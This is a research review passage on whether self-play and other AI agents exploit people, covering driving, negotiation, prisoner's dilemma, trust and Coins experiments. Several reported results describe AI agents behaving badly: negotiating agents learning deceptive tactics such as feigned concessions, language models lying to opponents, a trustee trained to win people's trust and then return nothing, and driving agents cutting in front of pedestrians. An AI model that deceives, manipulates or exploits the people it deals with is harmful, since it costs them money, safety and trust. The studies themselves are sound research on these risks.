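Copies of a self-play driving agent can coordinate on who goes first without using the rule that people use. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, without human data. They then set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way.

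The two copies never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the line from both cars, the order changed in only one situation. The copies seem to have used something other than the line to decide who went first, much as copies in the crossing game can learn the seat-one rule. A person on the main road would expect to go first, but the other car would often pull out, and the person would have to brake and lose time or risk a crash.

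Sisask and colleagues also tested the driving agents at crosswalks with simulated pedestrians. The car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove across behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. The agents received no reward for yielding to pedestrians. The pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they could not hesitate or step back, and they had no score that the car could reduce. There is also no baseline figure for how often human drivers stop at the same crosswalks.

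Self-play can produce drivers that yield too much rather than push ahead. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most failures of a well-trained self-play driver are timeouts, in which it keeps yielding or gets stuck in a deadlock. A driver that waits for a gap until time runs out holds up the cars behind it but does not take priority from anyone. Unlike the unanchored agent of Cornelisse and colleagues, this agent trained with many different rewards, which varied the weight given to safety, comfort and speed.

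Wei and colleagues' remedy could make such a driver more assertive. Their method returns to an earlier point in a failed drive, tries again in several styles from cautious to aggressive, and trains the agent to copy an attempt that succeeds. It rejects any attempt that makes another vehicle crash or leave the road, or do so sooner than it otherwise would have. But an attempt that forces another car to brake and wait can still pass, because the check does not count delays.

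## Do negotiating agents gain at the expense of the people they bargain with?

Agents that learn to negotiate by maximising their own points take large shares from simulated partners, but in tests with people they gained little or nothing, because people often walked away without a deal. GPT-5, a current language model, took about 60% of the gains when it haggled over a price with business students, but 46% when the negotiation covered several issues.

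### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a bargaining game that later studies have reused. Two players divide five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has a private point value for each type of item, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both get all 10. The players negotiate in a text chat and then separately enter the division they think they agreed on. Both players get 0 if their entries conflict or if they give up, which the game allows after ten turns.

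In one dialogue between an agent and a person, the items were a book, a hat and three balls.

| | Book | Hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The agent got the book and the hat, worth 10 points to it, and the person got the balls, worth 6 to them. No other division has a higher combined score. If the person had also taken the hat, they would have had 7 points and the agent 6. Compared with that split, the agent gained 4 points and the person lost 1, so the deal fits the definition of exploitation. But the person had earlier offered to take only the book, which would have given them 3 points and the agent 4. Compared with that offer, both gained. An agent that holds out for a higher score may be taking points from its partner, finding a better deal for both, or doing some of each.

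### Training with a partner who says yes

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of people and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then improved the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its own points. Its training partner was a frozen copy of the imitation model, because when both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. This was self-play only in a limited sense, since the partner could not learn to counter the network's tactics.

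They also tried an agent that planned. Before each message, it generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score.

The four resulting agents negotiated with the imitation model and with crowdworkers, who believed their partners were human. Each cell shows the agent's average score followed by its partner's, with failed negotiations counted as 0.

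| Agent | With the imitation model | With people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play and planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

With the imitation model as its partner, the agent that combined self-play and planning scored 2.9 points more than the imitation-only agent, and its partner scored 1.3 points less than the imitation-only agent's partner. With people, both scores were lower than in the imitation-only comparison, by 0.1 points for the agent and 1.6 for its partners. So the agent exploited the simulated partner, but it did not gain at the expense of people.

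The main reason is that people refused more often. This agent reached a deal in 94% of its dialogues with the imitation model but only 57% with people. It tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the imitation model. The problem isn't visible in the average scores for completed deals, which were 8.0 points for the agent and 7.1 for its partners.

The planning agent without self-play may be an exception. It scored 0.5 more with people than the imitation-only agent did, and its partners scored 0.4 less than that agent's partners, which fits the definition of exploitation. These differences are small, though, and Lewis and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

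The comparison with human pairs is less certain because it is unclear whether their average score counts failed negotiations as 0. Pairs of people agreed in 80.1% of dialogues and averaged 6.0 points each. If that average excludes failed negotiations, the figure to compare with the table is about 4.8. None of the four agents exploited people by either figure.

These experiments are among the closest things to a direct test because they involve real people, measure both players' returns, and include a form of self-play.

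### Language and honesty

Lewis and colleagues alternated four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on human dialogues to preserve the agent's English. Most of its new sentences were fluent, but the agent became slightly worse at predicting what people would write. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

The agent with self-play and planning annoyed people by starting messages with "deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. In the human dialogues it learned from, these phrases usually come just before the end, so the agent may have predicted that its partner would accept whatever came next.

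The agents also sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to them and gave them up later as if making a concession. In one dialogue over four books, two hats and a ball, only the hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and let the person have the rest. The agent got 10 points and the person got 6. If they had taken one hat each, the person would have had 8 and the agent 5.

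Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of agents asking for too much at first and then backing down, but they don't report how often this happened. They describe it as learned deception. Nobody designed the tactic, and it can raise an agent's score whether or not the agent represents what its partner believes.

### Practice with a stubborn partner

Chawla and colleagues argue that training against a frozen imitation model can't teach compromise. Most human dialogues in the data end in a deal, so a model that imitates them tends to agree whatever the terms. In one of their simulated dialogues, the partner accepted a division that gave it 0 points and the agent 8. An agent trained with such a partner has no reason to concede anything. Unlike most self-play agents, the trained agent did badly even with a copy of itself. Both copies kept repeating their demands, and they averaged only about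 1 point each.

They varied two parts of the training. The first was the reward. A "selfish" agent's reward was its own points, x. A "fair" agent lost three quarters of the gap between its points and its partner's, y:

reward = x − 0.75 |x − y|

The deal that gave the agent 8 points and its partner 0 is therefore worth only 2 to a fair agent, while a deal with 5 points each is worth 5.

The second was the training partner, which was either the imitation model or a selfish or fair agent that had itself trained with the imitation model. A dialogue that reached 20 messages ended with 0 for both sides, as if someone had walked away. This penalty matters when the partner is stubborn, because an agent that never gives way will then keep reaching the limit.

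About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six agents, one dialogue per person. The scores again count failed negotiations as 0.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's score | Agent's score | Combined score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
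| Fair | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

The first row is the standard method. Replacing its training partner with a selfish agent raised people's scores by about 1.5 points and halved the failures. The agent's own score rose by 0.3, well within the margin of error, since each agent's average has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4.

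The standard agent's harder bargaining lowered people's scores without clearly raising its own. Compared with the agent in the third row, the standard agent scored 0.3 points less and the people it met scored 1.5 less. Split up as before, that is a shared loss of 0.9 each and a transfer of 0.6 from the person to the agent. In completed deals alone, the standard agent scored 0.4 more than the third-row agent and people scored 1.0 less, which would have looked like exploitation.

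The standard agent did exploit programs that gave way. Against a fair agent that had trained with the imitation model, it averaged 8.7 points to the fair agent's 4.7, whereas two copies of that fair agent averaged about 6.6 each when they played each other. A fair partner tends to yield, so a selfish agent that trains with one gets little practice at compromise. This may be why such training did not help selfish agents deal with people.

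Chawla and colleagues had no pairs of people negotiate in this experiment, so it can only compare agents with one another.

### Why a selfish agent can leave value for its partner

Let a be the agent's points from a deal, h the person's points, and P(h) the probability that the person accepts a deal worth h. The agent's expected return from proposing the deal is

P(h) × a

If the partner accepts every offer, the agent earns the most by keeping as many points as it can. If the partner might reject an offer, the agent's average reward also depends on how much it offers. Suppose that people accept 4 points 60% of the time and 6 points 90% of the time. An agent that asks for 8 points and offers 4 averages 4.8. If it asks for 6 and offers 6, it averages 5.4, and the person's average rises from 2.4 to 5.4.

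The agent does even better if it can raise h without lowering a, by giving up items it doesn't value. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to look for good trades. In one test dialogue, the agent and a person bargained over a book, three hats and a ball. The book was worth 10 points to the person and 2 to the agent. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then gave up the book and settled for the ball and two hats. It got 7 points, and the person got the full 10. The agent missed a point by not taking the third hat, which was worth 1 to the agent and nothing to the person.

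Chawla and colleagues compare this result to Adam Smith's invisible hand. But the agent's self-interest protects the person only if the person is willing to leave over a bad offer. In this game, leaving is worth 0, so somebody who accepts any positive offer could end up with a single point. An agent that learned P(h) accurately for each person could offer each one just enough to keep them from leaving. The protection is also weaker when the person loses something by refusing, as in the crossing game.

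### Self-play with a language model

The agents described so far were small networks that had learned from human negotiations. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, without showing it any human dialogues from the game in their main experiments. They also varied the players' interests. If X is one player's points and Y the other's, the first player's reward was

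X + λY

and the second player's was Y + λX. The two divisions of the book, hat and balls discussed earlier show what λ does.

| λ | Type of game | Agent's reward if it gets 10 and the person 6 | Agent's reward if it gets 6 and the person 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common-payoff | 16 | 13 |
| 0 | Original, mixed-motive | 10 | 6 |
| −1 | Zero-sum | 4 | −1 |

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, and each game produced two transcripts, one from each player's side. Liao and colleagues kept the transcripts with above-average rewards, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. After every second round, they tested the model with people. They collected 1,175 dialogues with crowdworkers, who earned 20 cents per point in the original game and 10 cents in the common-payoff game.

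The results for the original game, λ = 0, were:

| | With copies: before | With copies: after | With people: before | With people: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Games with a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Games with a Pareto-optimal deal | 2.2% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |

The model's score with people rose sixfold, almost entirely because it reached more deals. Dividing its average score by the share of games with a deal gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. In dialogues with people, the correlation between rounds of training and the model's score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when Liao and colleagues removed the failed deals. In self-play, removing them lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34. The model therefore learned to score more per deal with copies of itself, but that skill did not carry over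 to people.

With training, the model reached more deals, but its score per deal didn't rise. This is evidence against learned exploitation, because a model that had learned to take more from people should have earned more per deal. People also get nothing when a deal fails, so the extra deals probably raised their scores too.

Liao and colleagues tested their model in self-play and with real people, but they don't report the people's own scores, which they must have recorded because they paid by the point. If the deals had become more wasteful, people could have got less from each one while the model got the same. A large loss of this kind is unlikely, because about two thirds of completed deals with people were Pareto-optimal both before and after training.

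The way Liao and colleagues selected transcripts helps to explain the result. At first, only 7% of games between copies ended in a deal and the average score was 0.4, so almost any deal with a positive score was above average. Early training therefore rewarded the model for completing a deal, regardless of its share. The untrained model often invented items or entered a division that contradicted the conversation. When the researchers used GPT-4 to check the transcripts, it flagged 27% of messages as false or inconsistent before training and 6% after.

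That improvement can be consistent with the deception in the 2017 agents. GPT-4 checked for impossible proposals, broken agreements and lies about point values. An agent can ask for an item that is worthless to it and later give it up without doing any of these.

The common-payoff version also improved with people, from a combined score of 4.6 to 11.6 at its best, before declining in later rounds. The zero-sum version failed. Unless a deal is a tie, one player gets a negative reward from it and would do better with no deal, so the model had few useful games to imitate. It learned to enter the items its partner should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both do this still make compatible entries, but a person enters their own items, so both entries claim the same items and both players get 0. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a valid agreement, so the policy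 was incompatible with human partners, but the agent gained nothing from these failures.

### Current models and trained negotiators

GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 against students at the end of a business school negotiation course. They measured how each pair divided the surplus, the value a deal adds beyond what the two sides would get by walking away.

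In one game, GPT-5 negotiated to buy a property from a student, and price was the only issue. It took an average of 60.3% of the surplus in 68 sessions, leaving the students 39.7%. Compared with an equal split, the students lost about a tenth of the surplus to the agent. But students never played this game against each other, and the student was always the seller, so some of the agent's advantage may come from the buyer's role.

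The other game was a job negotiation with several issues, such as salary and location. In 40 sessions, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. These students had just received coaching on how to trade one issue against another. They also played both roles, so a fixed advantage for one side should not affect the average.

In both games, about 92% of negotiations ended in a deal, so GPT-5 got its larger share of the property surplus without driving many students away, unlike the most aggressive agent from 2017.

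A person's share of the surplus doesn't show how many points they earned, because the size of the surplus can vary in the job game. In a similar job game, 23 pairs of students reached 87% of the largest possible surplus on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%. If GPT-5 also helped a human partner find better deals, that person could earn more than they would with another student, even with a smaller share. Zhu and colleagues did not pair students with GPT-5 in that game.

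The study also measured honesty in games between models, using language models as judges. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly larger shares. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the rate rose from 23% in games with several issues to 50% in the price game. In a price negotiation, there are fewer claims that the other side can check.

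### A comparison with human pairs

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) included the human comparison that the property game lacked. Two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer, and if the second rejects it, the second makes a counter-offer. If the first player rejects that, they make a final offer, and both players get 0 if the second rejects it. Each rejection reduces the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%, so the first player has the stronger position.

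One group of 26 people played against each other for ten rounds, and another group of 26 played against GPT-5.4. Roles were random, and people earned money according to their points in one randomly chosen round.

| Person's role | Average score with a person | Average score with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 51.4 | 56.3 |
| Second player | 38.0 | 36.7 |

Fu and colleagues give these averages only for people, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the model's scores. As first player, GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40 points and kept 60, and people accepted 86% of its opening offers. Even if it earned nothing after a rejection, it must have averaged at least about 51.5 points, compared with 51.4 for human first players against other people. GPT-5.4 thus seems to have exploited people in the second role, but only slightly, since they lost 1.3 points and it gained a few at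 most.

As first player, people gained at the model's expense. They offered GPT-5.4 an average of 38 points, compared with 42 for another person, and it accepted 85% of these offers. They scored about 5 points more than first players did against another person, and the model probably scored less than a person would have. Averaged over the two roles, people scored slightly more with GPT-5.4 (46.5 points) than with each other (44.7), despite their small loss as second player.

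The participants knew they were playing a program and that nobody would receive its points. This may explain some of the difference, particularly in the first role, where they chose how much to offer.

The form of the negotiation may matter as well. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers negotiated prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. The results resembled those between people in most conditions, but the models secured higher prices and kept more of the surplus when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. None of the models in these recent experiments had self-play training on the game, so a larger share for the model is little evidence of what self-play would teach.

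Results from separate groups of humans and models are even harder to apply to mixed pairs. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. Some groups contained only people (216 in all), and others contained only copies of a language model. In the version with three colours, human groups achieved 59% of the largest possible gain, and groups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, achieved 62%.

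People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often gave away more than it requested and sometimes proposed trades that would lose it money. GPT-4o traded with copies of itself, so another copy collected what it gave away. A person might have collected it instead, but people and GPT-4o never traded with each other.

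## How do people respond to an agent that takes more than its share?

People tend to cooperate less with an agent that takes more than its share, even when cooperating would earn them more. In a 2014 experiment, an extortionate program therefore earned fewer points than a generous one. In a 2016 experiment, the same extortionate program earned more than a generous one, but only when people knew that their partner was a program and had 500 rounds to learn how it behaved.

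Researchers designed or trained most of the agents in this section to take from a partner. These agents provide a comparison with self-play, where exploitation can arise as a by-product. Only the agents in a coin-collecting game, described later, both learned by self-play and played with people.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

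Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force the two scores into a fixed relation. With an extortionate strategy, the player's gains over mutual defection are a chosen multiple of the partner's. The player only has to remember the last round to use this strategy.

The strategy below uses a multiple of 3, and later experiments tested it on people. A is the agent's points, and H is the partner's points.

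| Last round | A | H | (A − 1) − 3(H − 1) | Agent's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 0 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This works because, in every row, the agent's expected cooperation changes from one round to the next by 1/13 of the number in the fourth column. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, then after both players cooperate, the agent's expected cooperation goes from 1 to 9/13, a change of −4/13. In the other rows, the changes are −13/13, 7/13 and 0.

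Over a whole game, these changes can't add up to more than 1 in either direction, because cooperation always lies between 0 and 1. In a long game, the average change per round is therefore close to zero, and so is the average of the fourth column. If A and H now stand for average points per round, this gives

A − 1 = 3(H − 1)

whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, so these are known as zero-determinant strategies.

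A partner who always defects gets 1 point a round, and so does the agent if it starts by defecting. A partner who always cooperates does better. In that case, if the agent cooperates in a fraction c of the rounds,

c = (9/13)c + (7/13)(1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. The agent averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 points, and the partner averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. The agent has gained 2.73 over mutual defection and the partner 0.91, a third as much.

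The agent scores 0.73 points more than it would if both players always cooperated, and the partner scores 1.09 less, so this is exploitation. Both still score more than they would if both always defected. The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time, even though this gives the agent most of the benefit.

The agent can fix the relation between the scores but not its own score, which depends on how much the partner cooperates. A larger multiple weakens the partner's reason to cooperate, because the most they can earn gets closer to the 1 point they would get by defecting. Press and Dyson compare the choice facing a partner who understands this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing may persuade the extortioner to ask for less, but it achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

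### Sixty rounds with an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The instructions left out whether the partner was a person or a program. Two of the programs were extortionate, one strongly (a multiple of 3) and one mildly (a multiple of 1.5).

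The other two programs were generous. A generous program enforces a similar relation between the players' scores, but based on how far each score falls below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If scores fall below 3, the strongly generous program's shortfall is three times its partner's. Here too, the partner earns the most by always cooperating, but then both players get 3.

According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later reanalysis of the data, each point was worth 10 euro cents. The table shows the programs' payoffs converted to points per round. People's scores against the strong programs are calculated from their average earnings of €17.65 and €26.78, which included €10 for taking part. Their scores against the mild programs are estimated from the relation between payoffs that those programs enforce.

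| Program | Program's score | Person's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 1.92 | 1.28 | 3.20 |
| Mildly extortionate | 2.08 | about 1.7 | about 3.8 |
| Mildly generous | 2.35 | about 2.6 | about 4.9 |
| Strongly generous | 2.37 | 2.80 | 5.17 |

The extortionate programs scored more than the people they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortionate programs rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people paired with an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those paired with a generous program.

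An agent can outscore its partner without exploiting them. The strongly extortionate program scored 0.45 points less than the strongly generous one, and its partners scored 1.52 points less than the generous program's partners. The extortionate program and its partners both scored well below the 3 points of mutual cooperation. The experiment had no pairs of humans to serve as a baseline. Against that baseline, the strongly extortionate program exploited people only if two people playing each other would average between 1.28 and 1.92 points, which would mean defecting in more than half of their rounds.

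Refusing to cooperate cost people money too. With the strongly extortionate program, each 10% reduction in a person's cooperation went with a loss of 0.29 points per round for the program and 0.11 for the person. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment and note that the ratio of the two losses, about 2.6, is typical of experiments in which people pay to punish each other. But we can learn little about people from this ratio, because the program's strategy forces it to be close to 3.

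It is also unclear how much of the refusal was meant as punishment. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. But people also cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise, and this habit alone could produce much of the difference between the programs. If a person begins by cooperating and then copies their partner's last move, both players cooperate in every round with the strongly generous program. With the strongly extortionate program, they sooner or later defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so the person can deprive the program of its gains without noticing the extortion.

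### Five hundred rounds with a known program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested the two strong programs again with 256 students. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether students knew their partner was a computer.

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students knew and played 500 rounds. When they knew but played 60 rounds, the two earned about the same. When they did not know, the generous program earned more at both game lengths. The people's scores below are estimates from the enforced relation, which the actual scores followed.

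| 500 rounds, known computer | Program's score | Person's score | Person's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate program | 2.94 | about 1.65 | 68% |
| Generous program | 2.26 | about 2.75 | 65% |

Compared with the generous program, the extortionate program earned about 0.7 points more per round, and its human partners earned about 1.1 less. The result became stronger with practice, as people's rate of cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points and people about 1.71, so by then it was exploiting them even when compared with full mutual cooperation.

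Time matters because the program's moves are partly random, so people need many rounds to discover that cooperating earns them more. It is harder to explain why knowing that the partner is a computer makes a difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine, and they found that people who knew they were playing a computer were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. These people may also have realised that the computer would not change its strategy if they refused to cooperate.

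*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people's cooperation depended on how their group behaved and not on whether a partner was labelled as AI.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found in *Playing Against the Machine* that people who could chat before every round used different strategies with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, than with another person. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move (about 40% of people). With the model, no one's play fitted that strategy best, and the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally (40%, compared with 15% with a human partner). People who had threatened to punish a defection did so only about half the time when their partner defected.

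Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit, but GPT-5.2 rarely took advantage of them. It opened by cooperating at least 90% of the time and seldom defected first. Because cooperation was so common, the experiment gives little evidence of how these people would have reacted to repeated defection.

None of the agents in these three experiments learned the game by self-play, though all the experiments involved real people.

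### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents to find ways of influencing people. One of their games was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person (the investor) receives 20 units and sends some amount x to an agent (the trustee). The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee returns a share r of it. The investor ends the round with

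20 − x + 3rx = 20 + (3r − 1)x

so investing pays only if the trustee returns more than a third.

The researchers recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. People generally invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these investments, then used it as a fixed proxy for human players while training two trustees by reinforcement learning. One trustee was rewarded for its own earnings, and the other lost reward for any difference between the two players' total earnings.

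The selfish trustee then played 209 new people and the fair one played 155. The selfish trustee earned significantly more than the fair or random trustee. The fair trustee produced the smallest difference between the players' earnings. When a person invested 10 units, for example, the fair trustee tended to return about 30% of the tripled amount, which left both players with about 20.

The selfish trustee began with large repayments, which encouraged people to invest, and then cut them sharply. In the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to people who invested very little. In the last round, when there was no future investment to encourage, it returned nothing. Its partners very likely earned less than the fair trustee's partners, because it returned a smaller share and people invested less with it over time. Those lower earnings would count as exploitation if the fair trustee is the baseline.

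People could respond only by investing less, and those who trusted the early repayments had few rounds left to recover. They could still limit their losses by investing nothing, which guaranteed 20 units a round.

This kind of exploitation depends on a good model of people, which self-play alone does not provide. In another of the experiments, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and an agent decided when each square would give a reward. The agent had to assign the same number of rewards to both squares but still got people to pick its target square 70% of the time. An agent trained on the human proxy steered that proxy to the target in 76% of choices, while one trained on a standard learning algorithm did so in only 58%.

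### When both agents extort

An agent can also learn to extort a partner that simply adapts to it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed this in simulated 100-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with no human players.

The researchers first trained an agent with partners whose strategies were random but fixed. The agent learned to work out each partner's strategy during a game and switch to the most profitable reply. They then froze this agent, so that it still adapted within a game but no longer learned from one game to the next, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by responding to its moves in a way that made cooperation its more profitable choice, and then cooperating less in return.

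When two of these extortionate agents were trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate, both within games and through training, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation. An extortioner benefits when its partner gives in, but a partner that applies the same pressure changes which behaviour earns more reward.

Agents learned to cooperate when they trained half the time with other learning agents and half the time with random fixed strategies, but learned to defect when they trained only with another learning agent. Training only with another learning agent is close to self-play, and it produced agents that left both players badly off without either exploiting the other.

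*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result for S++, an algorithm that switches between several ready-made strategies. When two copies of S++ played Chicken, each tried to bully the other in the early rounds. They learned to cooperate once this failed, though learning to do so sometimes took more than 50 rounds. S++ also played with 58 people and scored about as well with them as they did with each other.

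People's responses are a mixture of these cases. Participants who played 500 rounds with a partner they knew was a computer gradually gave in, as the frozen agent did, but those who played 60 rounds with an unknown partner mostly did not.

### Self-play agents in Coins

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play a game called Coins with agents trained by self-play. Two players of different colours move around a small room and collect coins, each of which matches one player's colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair's combined score is highest if each player collects only coins of their own colour.

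The selfish agents trained only for their own points. The prosocial agents had a social value orientation of 45°, meaning they aimed for an equal balance between their own reward and their partner's. In self-play, the selfish agents learned to pick up every coin they could reach, and their combined score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They collected fewer coins, but their combined score rose.

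In an invented example, a selfish agent plays a one-minute game with a person. The game produces about 18 coins, nine of each colour. The players are equally quick, so they split any coins they both want.

| Agent | Person | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes own colour | Takes own colour | 9 | 9 |
| Takes every coin | Takes own colour | 13.5 | −4.5 |
| Takes every coin | Takes every coin | 0 | 0 |

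The selfish agent exploits a person who takes only coins of their own colour. If the person retaliates by taking every coin too, the agent loses all of its gain and the person immediately does better than before. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a person who refuses an extortioner loses points.

In three studies, 501 people played with these agents. Half of the agents were also clumsy, which meant that a random action replaced the chosen one 50% of the time. In the first two studies, each person played with all four types. They preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. They preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient selfish one, perhaps because a clumsy agent takes fewer coins. One participant wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Some who had taken points from a prosocial agent said they felt guilty.

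People tended to prefer agents with whom they had scored more, but their impressions of the agents were a better guide to their preferences. The table gives the share of the variation that each model explains. (The measure is slightly different in the third study.)

| | Person's score | Perceived warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference, first study | 36% | 44% |
| Stated preference, second study | 21% | 50% |
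| Choice to play again, third study | 10% | 24% |

In the third study, each person played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play another round with it or play alone. A one-point increase in perceived warmth, on a five-point scale, about doubled the odds of choosing the agent. Perceived competence made no clear difference.

An agent that takes a person's coins will probably seem cold as well as lower their score, so perceived warmth and score are related. But warmth still predicted people's choices when McKee and colleagues took the score into account. A person may therefore leave an agent because of how it treated them, even if they did reasonably well with it.

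These studies paired self-play agents with real people, but they had no human pairs as a baseline and mainly compared preferences. They do not show how much the selfish agents gained from people or how much people lost.

### Refusing a language model's offer

In *Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction using Biometrics and a Gaming Setup*, Daza, Irigoyen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the role of a calculating, self-interested player in a study with 15 people. Their reported percentages correspond to 11 games.

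After some scripted conversation, both sides chose whether to share or steal. If both shared, each got 2 points. If only one stole, it got 3 and the other got 1. If both stole, neither got anything. The study describes the game as an adapted prisoner's dilemma, but these payoffs make it a form of Chicken, because a player whose partner steals does better to share. The reported figures imply that both sides shared in eight games, only the model stole in two, and both stole in one. The model therefore averaged 2 points and people about 1.6. Both would have averaged 2 if they had always shared, so people did slightly worse than that and the model did no better. The model gained one point in each of the two games where only it stole, but lost two in the game where both did.

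The winner then proposed how to divide a second reward, with ties settled at random. The options were 50–50, 60–40 and 90–10, and if the other side rejected the offer, both got nothing. People rejected every 90–10 offer from the model but accepted all but one of its 60–40 offers. When people proposed the split, they always chose 50–50.

These results are only suggestive because there were so few games, but they fit the bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues, where people usually accepted when GPT-5.4 proposed to keep 60 of 100 points for itself.

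### What makes exploitation last

A person's refusal ends exploitation if it brings the agent's return down to the baseline. How much the person loses by refusing depends on the game. Against the strongly extortionate program, a person who gives up 0.24 points a round (from 1.91 to 1.67) reduces the program's score from 3.73 to 3, the score for mutual cooperation. In the crossing game, a person loses 150 points each time they refuse to yield, so giving way to an agent that always goes is much more attractive. In Coins, a person loses nothing by retaliating.

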